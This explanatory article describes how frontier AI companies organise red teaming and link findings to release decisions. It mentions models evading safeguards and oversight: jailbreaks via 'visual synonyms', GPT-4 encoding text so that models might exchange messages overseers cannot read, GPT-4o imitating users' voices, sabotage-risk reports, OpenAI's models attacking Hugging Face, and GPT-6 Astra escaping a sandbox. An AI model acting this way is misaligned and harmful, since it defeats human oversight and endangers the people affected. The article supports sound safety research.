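# How frontier AI developers organise adversarial testing, and how it relates to evaluation research

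## What is adversarial testing, and how does it differ from an evaluation?

Adversarial testing, more commonly called red teaming, is the deliberate attempt to make an AI model or system fail or reveal a dangerous ability. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pay people to do this before releasing a model, and often afterwards. Those people, together with any AI systems that help them, form the red team. A red teamer may try to persuade a chatbot to break its rules, check whether it can explain something that would help a criminal, or talk to it for hours and record anything odd.

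An evaluation is a repeatable test with fixed tasks, a fixed procedure and a scoring rule, so that a developer can compare results across models and dates. Developers run both evaluations and adversarial tests on the same model, and people sometimes call either one "red teaming". But the two produce different knowledge, and neither can substitute for the other.

### From war games to language models

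Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The phrase seems to be more recent. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, report that the US military was using it formally by the 1960s, when a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army began teaching officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans, and called this red teaming too.

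Computer security adopted the older sense of red teaming, imitating an enemy. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered such teams in the 1980s to probe classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorised to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation's defences. Success is usually clear to everyone because it depends on whether the team got in.

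Some large technology firms have had red teams for AI since 2019, according to Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022). *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed red-team exercises as a way for developers to demonstrate that they were paying attention to misuse. OpenAI carried out preliminary risk assessments for its text model GPT-3 and its code-writing model Codex. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that these assessments laid the groundwork for the company's use of outside testers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. Anthropic started with crowdworkers in mid-2022, before it had released its assistant Claude. According to Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), few standards for red teaming language models existed at the time, and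 the company asked the crowdworkers to use their own judgement about what to attack instead of giving them specific threats to look for. Anthropic later joined a set of commitments announced at the White House on 21 July 2023. These included "internal and external security testing" of AI systems, as quoted in Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), with biosecurity and cybersecurity among the risks to guard against.

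*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review which found that the security and AI communities work mostly independently, each with its own researchers and conferences. The paper argues that AI red teaming would do better as a specialised branch of the security profession.

### Two definitions from 2023

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined "AI red-teaming" as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI systems, which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and together with the developers. The order lists harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviours, limitations, and risks from misuse as examples of what testers might find. The definition no longer has legal force, because President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's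 *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Much of the later literature still quotes the definition and argues with it.

The other definition comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its *What is Red Teaming?*, also from 2023, defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

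Both definitions cover whole systems as well as the models inside them, and both are looser than the security definition. Under the order, red teams "most often" use adversarial methods, but they don't have to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that a test could therefore qualify without any attack. The definitions differ in what testers look for. The order refers to flaws, while the Forum lists harmful capabilities first, and a capability need not be a flaw in the ordinary sense. A model that can explain virology at an expert level is working as its makers intended, and that may be the problem. The order covers such cases only through its last example, misuse.

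Feffer and colleagues found the order's wording "strikingly vague". It leaves open which risks red teaming can catch, who besides the developers should take part, how testers should document and report what they find, and whether red teaming is enough by itself. They asked whether it was "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes". Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have narrowed the idea, because they mostly attack a finished model, whereas red teaming in the Fort Leavenworth sense would question a project before anyone built it. Both criticisms can be right, since the field now counts many kinds of problem as flaws but looks for them mostly in finished models.

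The vagueness causes a practical problem. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) observes that red teaming works better when the organisers define success clearly beforehand, so that everyone can agree when the team has found a flaw. It is easy to agree that a team has broken into a protected system, but often harder to agree that a chatbot's answer is "offensive" or "dangerous". In those cases a grader, which can be a person, a rule or an AI model, has to decide whether the response counts as a failure.

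### Three questions a test can ask

Testers may check what a model can do, whether its safeguards work, or what it tends to do when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. A safeguard here is any measure that prevents or limits harmful use, such as a trained refusal, a filter or account monitoring.

Some adversarial tests look for abilities. While red teaming GPT-4, testers discovered that the model could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, which rewrites data as a string of ordinary characters. This ability is harmless in itself, but OpenAI went on to study whether the model could encrypt or compress text so that another model could recover it, presumably because two such models could exchange messages that a human overseer would not easily read. Tests of ability look for the best performance a model is capable of, so they depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw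 that performance out. A poor result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. In Anthropic's 2023 biology project, for example, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with the company's model, learned how to "jailbreak" it (get round its trained refusals), and used a special interface without the monitoring that covers the public product. The project deliberately set these safeguards aside because the experts wanted to know what the model could do without them.

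Safeguards call for a different test. Imagine that a school gives its pupils a tutoring chatbot, with an instruction to offer hints and never the finished answer. The tester already knows that the model can solve the equation, and wants to find out whether a pupil can coax the solution out of it, for example by asking for a "worked example" that uses the same numbers. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers similarly used "visual synonyms" to get past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images, and that OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system.

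The speech feature of GPT-4o is a good example of an unprompted tendency. The assistant should always speak in one of its preset voices, but during red teaming, testers found instances in which it imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues treat this partly as a fraud and impersonation problem and partly as a product defect, since users expect the voice they chose.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. When a model refuses a request, testers learn that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but not whether the model had the knowledge. A model that behaves well in ordinary conversation may still misbehave under pressure. Testers also need different versions of the model, one without safeguards to find the underlying risk and one close to the final product to find how much of that risk remains. Microsoft tested both. In late 2022, more than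 20 of its own experts probed the raw GPT-4 model, without Microsoft's safeguards, to list as many risks as they could. Later, more than 50 experts tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use the model, with safeguards included. They had the earlier list to work from and still found new risks, which suggests that testing the model alone misses some dangers that arise in the product.

### Existence and frequency

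A red-team finding proves that a failure can occur, while an evaluation estimates how often it occurs under stated conditions. This difference matters more for language models than for most older software because a model's output is normally partly random. A model can refuse a request and then answer it in full when the same request is sent again.

One recording of GPT-4o speaking in a tester's voice shows that this failure is possible in that version of the model, but not whether it happens in one conversation in fifty or one in five million. The tester's notes won't help much to estimate the rate, because the tester chose what to try, probably tried unusual things, and stopped to write a report when one of them worked.

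To get a rate, a developer has to fix the conditions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it assembles 1,000 recorded conversations, plays each to the model with the same settings, and grades every reply with a program that compares it with the preset voice. If 40 replies stray from that voice, the estimated rate is 4 per cent, give or take about one percentage point. The developer can then play the same recordings to the next version and see whether the rate has fallen, which it could not learn from testers' anecdotes.

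Even if no reply strays in 1,000 test conversations, the failure may still be there. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, about one in twenty such runs would show no failures, since 0.997^1,000 is roughly 0.05. A product that handles a million conversations a day would then produce about 3,000 failures daily. A longer run with no failures would lower the upper bound on the failure rate, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations, but it would not rule out failures in conditions that were never tested. If the model imitated voices only when a television was on in the background, and every recording came from a quiet room, the developer could run a million conversations and count zero failures. The developer would find the problem only if someone thought to test with a television on. Tech Policy Press' *Red Teaming AI* describes a similar contrast between common evaluations, which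 measure a system against expectations specified in advance, and red teaming, which pushes it towards bad behaviour, including behaviour that nobody expected.

The share of a red team's attacks that succeed reflects the testers' habits as well as the model's weaknesses, so it should not be treated as a failure rate. Anthropic's early work with crowdworkers led to the release of 38,961 attacks. But Feffer and colleagues note that testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, and that harder areas may have gone entirely untested.

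How useful it is to show that something can happen, without measuring how often, depends on what the test is meant to find out. One example can be very useful in testing a safeguard, because an attacker who learns one reliable way round a filter can use it every time and pass it on to others, whatever the average failure rate. OpenAI hardly needed to know that rate before it closed the gap that the visual synonyms had exposed. One example is less useful in testing for a dangerous ability. Anthropic's biology project began with threat models, which set out who might cause harm, by what route, and what the AI system would add. They also covered how accurately and how often a model must give information for it to become dangerous, because doing harm often requires many correct pieces of information. If a task has ten steps and success at each is independent of the others, a model that gets each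 step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about 35 per cent of the time. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it about 90 per cent of the time, and a tester who has seen one alarming answer cannot tell which of the two they are testing.

When a capability is new, Ahmad and colleagues point out, people have to explore it through red teaming first, because reliable benchmarks do not yet exist and nobody has enough experience with the system to know what an ideal benchmark would measure. But exploration alone is a poor basis for comparing different companies' models. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2024, when it wrote that developers may use different techniques against the same threat model, or carry out the same technique quite differently. Microsoft likewise concluded that its weekly red-team sprints on Bing Chat could not replace measurement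 at scale, but the examples they found became the starting point for the datasets it used in that measurement.

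## Who does the testing inside the companies?

At Anthropic, researchers test what a new model can do, a mostly separate set of engineers checks whether its safeguards hold, and other colleagues study how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI used to assign the most severe risks to one team, called Preparedness, but in August 2026 the company and the Financial Times disagreed about whether that team still existed. Outsiders learn about these arrangements mainly from job advertisements, staff blogs and press reports of internal memos. Companies reorganise often, so an accurate description can be out of date within months.

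### The Frontier Red Team at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known testers are the Frontier Red Team, which Logan Graham helped to found in 2022 and was leading in September 2025. *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the team had about 15 researchers that month. Graham told Goldman that a security red team protects a company from attackers, while his tries to protect society from the company's own models by discovering what they can do before those abilities become dangerous.

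*Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) describes two main kinds of job on the team. Heaton, a member of the team, wrote it when they were recruiting in February 2025. Some staff build and run the evaluations for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. These engineers design tests with specialists, build sealed-off computing environments to run them safely, and write software to analyse the results. They also do part of the elicitation by building the tools that let a model work through a long task step by step.

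Other staff each research a single field. In early 2025 the team had small sub-teams for autonomy (what a model can do without human direction), biosecurity and cybersecurity. Each researcher starts with a threat model for the field, designs evaluations for the abilities that would make a model dangerous there, runs those evaluations at scale, and tries to predict when a model will acquire the abilities it still lacks. The researchers also build safe demonstrations of dangerous capabilities to show experts and officials.

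Much of this work is evaluation in the strict sense, despite the team's name. Goldman reports that the team runs thousands of tests in high-risk fields, and Heaton gives at least as much space to building repeatable tests as to open-ended probing. So the people at Anthropic who explore a new danger often also measure it later.

Few of the team members whose backgrounds are public are stereotypical hackers. Goldman mentions a bioengineering expert and three physicists. Graham studied economics, took a doctorate in machine learning and advised the British prime minister on science and technology. His colleague Keane Lucas is a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. Graham said he values "craftiness" above any particular background. He also said people who choose the team are probably more "AGI-pilled" than most, meaning convinced that AI models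 will keep getting better. That conviction may make them look harder for dangerous abilities. It could also incline them to read an ambiguous result as a warning, though nobody has published evidence that it does.

Anthropic's red team has stayed small. An earlier Wall Street Journal report, as summarised by the newsletter Ben's Bites, put it at 11 people. In March 2026 Anthropic combined the team with two others, and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the three together at around 30 people. The red team therefore can't have grown far beyond the figure Goldman reported.

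A group of that size relies heavily on people outside it. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of work on four model releases. For cybersecurity, the team worked with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 machines, in which a model had to find weaknesses and move from one computer to the next. For biology, it ran small experiments in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The participants included Anthropic employees and people from an outside firm, Sepal AI. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but even their highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

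### Who the Frontier Red Team reports to

Accounts differ slightly on where the team sits in the company. In February 2025 Heaton wrote that it was "embedded inside both Anthropic's policy and research organizations". Seven months later Goldman placed it in the policy division under Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and called this unusual. Both may be right if the team formally reported to Clark while its members worked among researchers day to day. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, dated 7 March 2026, still described a small technical research team within the Policy organisation.

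That description soon went out of date. On 11 March, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, which studies the risks of AI and publishes what it learns. Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team into it, along with a team that studies how people use AI and a team of economists. Clark leads the Institute, with the new title of Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck took over the Public Policy team, which deals with matters such as export controls and energy prices. The testers therefore still work under Clark but no longer belong to the team that argues Anthropic's positions to governments. It is unclear how much this changed their daily work, since the Institute also exists to inform people outside the company.

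The team's stated remit has also changed a little. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, an undated web page that describes the team after the move, lists its subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Anthropic says there that the team prototypes defences as well as producing evidence of risks. Biology is no longer listed separately, though it could fall under national security. Recent projects on the page include a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which is closer to helping defenders than to testing Claude.

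### Safeguards and alignment testing at Anthropic

A separate safeguards team at Anthropic tests whether Claude refuses harmful requests. In September 2025 the team reported to the company's technical leadership, according to Goldman, and its concerns included requests that might damage a user's mental health or encourage self-harm. A physicist who studies whether a model could help with a cyberattack might not know what to look for in such requests.

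Anthropic's safeguards work includes policy vulnerability testing. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, outside specialists first identify concerns in areas such as terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health. Testers then give the model difficult prompts on those subjects and assess its answers against the company's policies. The method is qualitative and relies more on the specialists' judgement than on a score. Before the 2024 US election, for instance, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to learn when Claude might give voters outdated information. The company then added a banner that sent users to a reliable source. The Frontier Red Team would have had little reason to look for this problem, because giving outdated election information is not a dangerous capability.

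Other safeguards staff work on the defences themselves. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards* advertises a job on a research team that studies how well models resist jailbreaks, how to automate red teaming, and how to monitor use. In July 2026 the company also advertised for a *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*, at a salary of $320,000, to look for vulnerabilities across its finished products before malicious actors could exploit them. This is close to the work of an ordinary security red team.

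Alignment testing checks whether a model itself behaves as its makers intend. Anthropic says its Alignment team works to understand the risks of AI models and to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless".

All of these people may therefore study the same ability. SiliconANGLE reported that the Frontier Red Team had Claude search Firefox's code for vulnerabilities and later tested whether it could develop exploits for them by itself. Those tests examined what the model can do. A safeguards tester would want to know whether a customer could get the same help with an attack despite the company's filters. An alignment researcher might ask whether the model would break into a computer without being told to, because doing so helped with another task.

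The boundaries between teams are not strict. In an advertisement for a safety research engineer, Anthropic listed work on tools for testing jailbreaks, questions for testing a model's reasoning, and experiments that feed into the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, the company also set a goal that crosses team boundaries. It aimed to develop an internal method for getting round its filters on chemical and biological weapons that would match the combined findings of participants in its bug bounty, which pays members of the public to report weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October with an automated system.

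### OpenAI's reorganisation and the dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's counterpart to the Responsible Scaling Policy is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The company also had a Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

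Johannes Heidecke's work at OpenAI covered the preparedness evaluations until July 2026. He joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work also included model alignment and rule-based rewards, which train a model with signals drawn from written rules. So even before the reorganisation, one executive's work covered both the testing of dangerous abilities and part of the training meant to make models safe.

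On 10 July WIRED reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment and became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen wrote that one reason for the demands on safety was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them at shorter intervals. A faster schedule gives a company a reason to want testers close to the people who build the models, but whether they should be that close is a separate question.

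By Stan's count, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The company had also closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*. The team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then resigned a few days before Heidecke's exit became public. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July, and that the Financial Times reported the departure of the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, in August. Agarwal co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red teaming, so the company lost some of its experience of organising such work when she left.

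In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had gone further and disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) relayed the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. By this account, OpenAI had given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Nobody seemed to have lost their job. Constantin objected that no single team now had "the whole picture".

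"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same words. The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain as head of safety. On 18 August, The Next Web added this denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

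The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both describe specialists leading separate subjects, and The Next Web's update treats that arrangement as undisputed. They disagree about whether those specialists still form a team, which could affect the work. If a new model is moderately good at both planning laboratory work and breaking into computers, the biology and cybersecurity leads may each find nothing alarming, even though a criminal could use both abilities to steal the designs for a dangerous organism and then produce it. Someone has to consider the two results together, which would be routine in a single team. Under the arrangement OpenAI described, Jain or people who work directly for her might do this, but the statement did not explain how she combines the findings or how many people do the testing.

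The spokesperson also called Jain "head of safety", without the "interim" used in the July memo. The statement did not mention Glaese, to whom Jain reported in July. If she still did, the specialists' results would pass through Jain to an executive who was also responsible for research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's approach to risk by stage, from containing models during research to monitoring them inside the company and protecting against misuse after release. The August statement still appears to be the latest public account of who reports to whom.

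The merger cannot have been a response to the July attack by OpenAI's own models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. WIRED reported the merger on 10 July, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. The change to Preparedness, whatever exactly it was, came a few weeks after the attack, but neither account of the change gives the attack as the reason.

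### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Goldman wrote in September 2025 that the red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's did. In an early Google DeepMind project that fits this description, researchers used one language model to write questions that might lead another model, Gopher, to give harmful answers, and published the method as a research paper. The Frontier Model Forum explains that they automated the work because manual testing depends on the tester's creativity and can miss something critical.

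For its tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat in 2022 and 2023, Microsoft assembled employees from law, policy, engineering, research, security and responsible AI instead of giving the whole job to a specialist team. It also gave a small group of national security specialists access to the raw model and interviewed them about what they found. In the weekly sprints on Bing Chat, the testers focused on the features and risks that mattered most at that point and passed the results to the colleagues responsible for measurement and for fixes.

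A mixed group is attractive because a lawyer and a security engineer will probably notice different failures in the same chatbot. But it may lack continuity, because people who have other jobs are less likely to be available to test the next model. The Frontier Model Forum's account dates from 2023, and Microsoft may well organise the work differently now.

### What changes with the team's place in the company

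Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's position in the company shapes its incentives. She said that by putting the Frontier Red Team under policy, Anthropic signals that catastrophic risks are political and reputational as well as technical. She thought this probably gave the company leverage in Washington, and that it showed how talk of safety "doubles as strategy".

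Anthropic acknowledges the connection. Clark called the placement a "very intentional decision", because he wanted the team's evidence to guide public debate as well as the company's choices. Graham knew of no other team explicitly assigned to find such risks and tell the world about them. In its 2025 progress report, Anthropic wrote that the work helps it "move faster, not slower", since it can plan tests and security measures in advance. A policy team therefore has good reason to publish an alarming result, which a product team might prefer to fix quietly. It also has some reason to choose subjects that interest governments and to present the company as acting responsibly. Weedon's point concerns incentives, and she did not claim that Anthropic had distorted a finding.

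Product safety teams base their tests on the product. Microsoft's testers spent each week on priority features, and Anthropic's policy vulnerability testing starts from the rules that its users must follow. This approach suits harms that depend on how people use a system, such as a chatbot's bad advice to someone in distress. It is less suited to an ability that no current product uses, because there is no feature to test and perhaps no relevant rule. Security staff tend to start with an attacker and a route into the system, so they may find a weakness in a login page or a connected tool that someone who only talks to the model would never see. Researchers are more likely to care about why a failure happens and whether a method works on other models. That helps with general defences, but they may have little interest in an awkward fault in one product.

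Teams also differ in their access to models. Some participants in the biology experiments used a preview of Claude 3.7 Sonnet designed to refuse harmful requests less often. A research team that works beside the people who train the model can ask for such a version informally. A policy team may have to negotiate for it, which is perhaps why Heaton's team was part of both organisations. But a policy team may find it easier to reach people outside the company. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff tested Claude in a classified environment because of the secrecy around nuclear weapons.

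It is harder to tell from an organisation chart how much authority testers have. Those closest to the model or the product can often fix the problems they find. Anthropic's safeguards staff, for example, work with the teams that fine-tune Claude, and Anthropic writes that test findings directly shape its policies, training and detection systems. A policy team usually has to persuade others to make changes, but it may still influence a release. In February 2025 Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 10 days while members of the Frontier Red Team examined worrying results from a biology trial, according to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, a summary of reporting by TIME. Herb Lin of Stanford University told Goldman that the real test is whether a company will put its business interests second when such concerns arise, and that this depends on who is in charge at the time.

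The table below compares the teams at the four companies described above and leaves out Meta and xAI. "Not stated" means the detail is not in the sources named in this section, though it may be public elsewhere.

| Company and team | Main task | Professions mentioned | Size | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | Finding dangerous abilities and publicising them | AI researchers and engineers, physicists, a bioengineering expert | About 15 (September 2025) | Jack Clark, through the Anthropic Institute (March 2026) |
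| Anthropic, Safeguards | Testing products, filters and compliance with usage rules | Research engineers, red-team engineers; outside subject experts | Not stated | Technical leadership (September 2025) |
| Anthropic, Alignment | Understanding and correcting models' own behaviour | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Assessing severe risks from cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement | Research leaders for each subject | Not stated | Saachi Jain, head of safety (OpenAI, August 2026); the Financial Times reports that the team no longer exists |
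| Google DeepMind, safety evaluations | Testing its own models for safety | AI researchers | Not stated | Close to technical security and research (September 2025); no executive named |
| Microsoft, groups for GPT-4 and Bing Chat | Finding risks in the raw model, then in the product | Law, policy, engineering, research, security, responsible AI | More than 20, then more than 50 (2022–2023) | Not stated |

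## How do the findings reach a release decision?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, testers and other specialists assemble the evidence about a new model, and senior executives decide whether to release it. Neither company's published rules give the red team a veto. A tester's influence depends largely on what the company has promised to do after a bad result, and on whether the executives find that result convincing.

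### From a tester's report to a threshold

If a red teamer at OpenAI gets past a new model's safeguards and has it write a working attack on a web browser, they have found a jailbreak, and the company will try to fix the weakness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes keeping jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and trying them again on the new model, which is known as regression testing. The company also runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate new jailbreaks. In September 2026 it was still working with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, so two developers could easily have rated the same one differently.

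The attack is also evidence of what the model can do, regardless of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open a new route to such harm.

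Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model that might reach a threshold. For each evaluation, staff choose in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached the threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming or a laboratory study. One browser attack would probably not settle whether the model has crossed a threshold, but it could make the group distrust a score that suggests it has not.

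If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. Red teamers also contribute at this stage, because OpenAI suggests judging safeguards partly by the resources an attacker needs to get past them and the time it takes to fix a new jailbreak. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

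Anthropic, by contrast, publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule separate from its model releases. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, it publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. A new model gets a system card, plus a separate risk analysis if it is significantly more capable than the models Anthropic has already analysed. Internal experts draft each Risk Report, colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the decision-makers receive both the draft and the criticism.

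Since October 2024 Anthropic has not tied its thresholds to a fixed list of tests, because it thought predefined tests might miss new risks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

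### Who may decide, and who may object

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse. The decision-maker can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details.

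When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed further safeguards or restrictions. Someone in that job could have considerable influence on a release without the authority to stop it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, must both approve a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The company needs approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

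Anthropic's staff have several ways to object. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. These protections are most useful to a tester who thinks Anthropic has broken its own rules, since one who thinks it followed them and still made a bad decision can only try to persuade the people in charge.

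Those people also propose changes to the thresholds, which the board then approves. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, giving technical reasons. In July, for example, it had to decide whether a model would cross the threshold if AI tools were speeding up research but overall progress stayed level, and concluded that it would not. There is no sign that Anthropic changed a threshold to let a particular model through, but it could do so, and testers would then have to compare their results with the new threshold.

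### When the tests are unfinished or unclear

OpenAI's rules require it to run the automated evaluations before release. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence, but leadership does not have to wait for it. For models that reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company also treats any single result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because elicitation may improve later.

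Anthropic has no equivalent list of tests to complete, so its executives have more room to decide when the evidence is sufficient. For example, in February 2026 the company had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold then in force, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) determined that it had not, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It had promised such reports for its stronger models so that it would not have to rely on the threshold judgement alone.

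### Ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A year earlier, an unclear result had caused the ten-day delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to TIME's account as retold by Hvylya, five members of the Frontier Red Team learned that the biology trial indicated the model could help terrorists make weapons. They studied the data for hours but still could not tell whether the model was safe.

The testers' doubt was enough to postpone the release, and they did not have to prove that the model was dangerous. But the account leaves out who ordered the delay, what the team learned during it, and whether Anthropic would have cancelled the release if the doubt had remained. It also draws on Logan Graham's recollections and reflects well on the company, and readers are less likely to hear about a warning that executives dismissed.

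### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI has published much more about how it assessed GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

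A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

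Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from ordinary user access to full control. These tests were valuable because a perfect score on a possibly contaminated benchmark leaves a lot of doubt about a model's ability. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

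OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and other defenders were to get access later. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring had to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra did not refuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI accepted this drawback for its customers because of what the tests had found.

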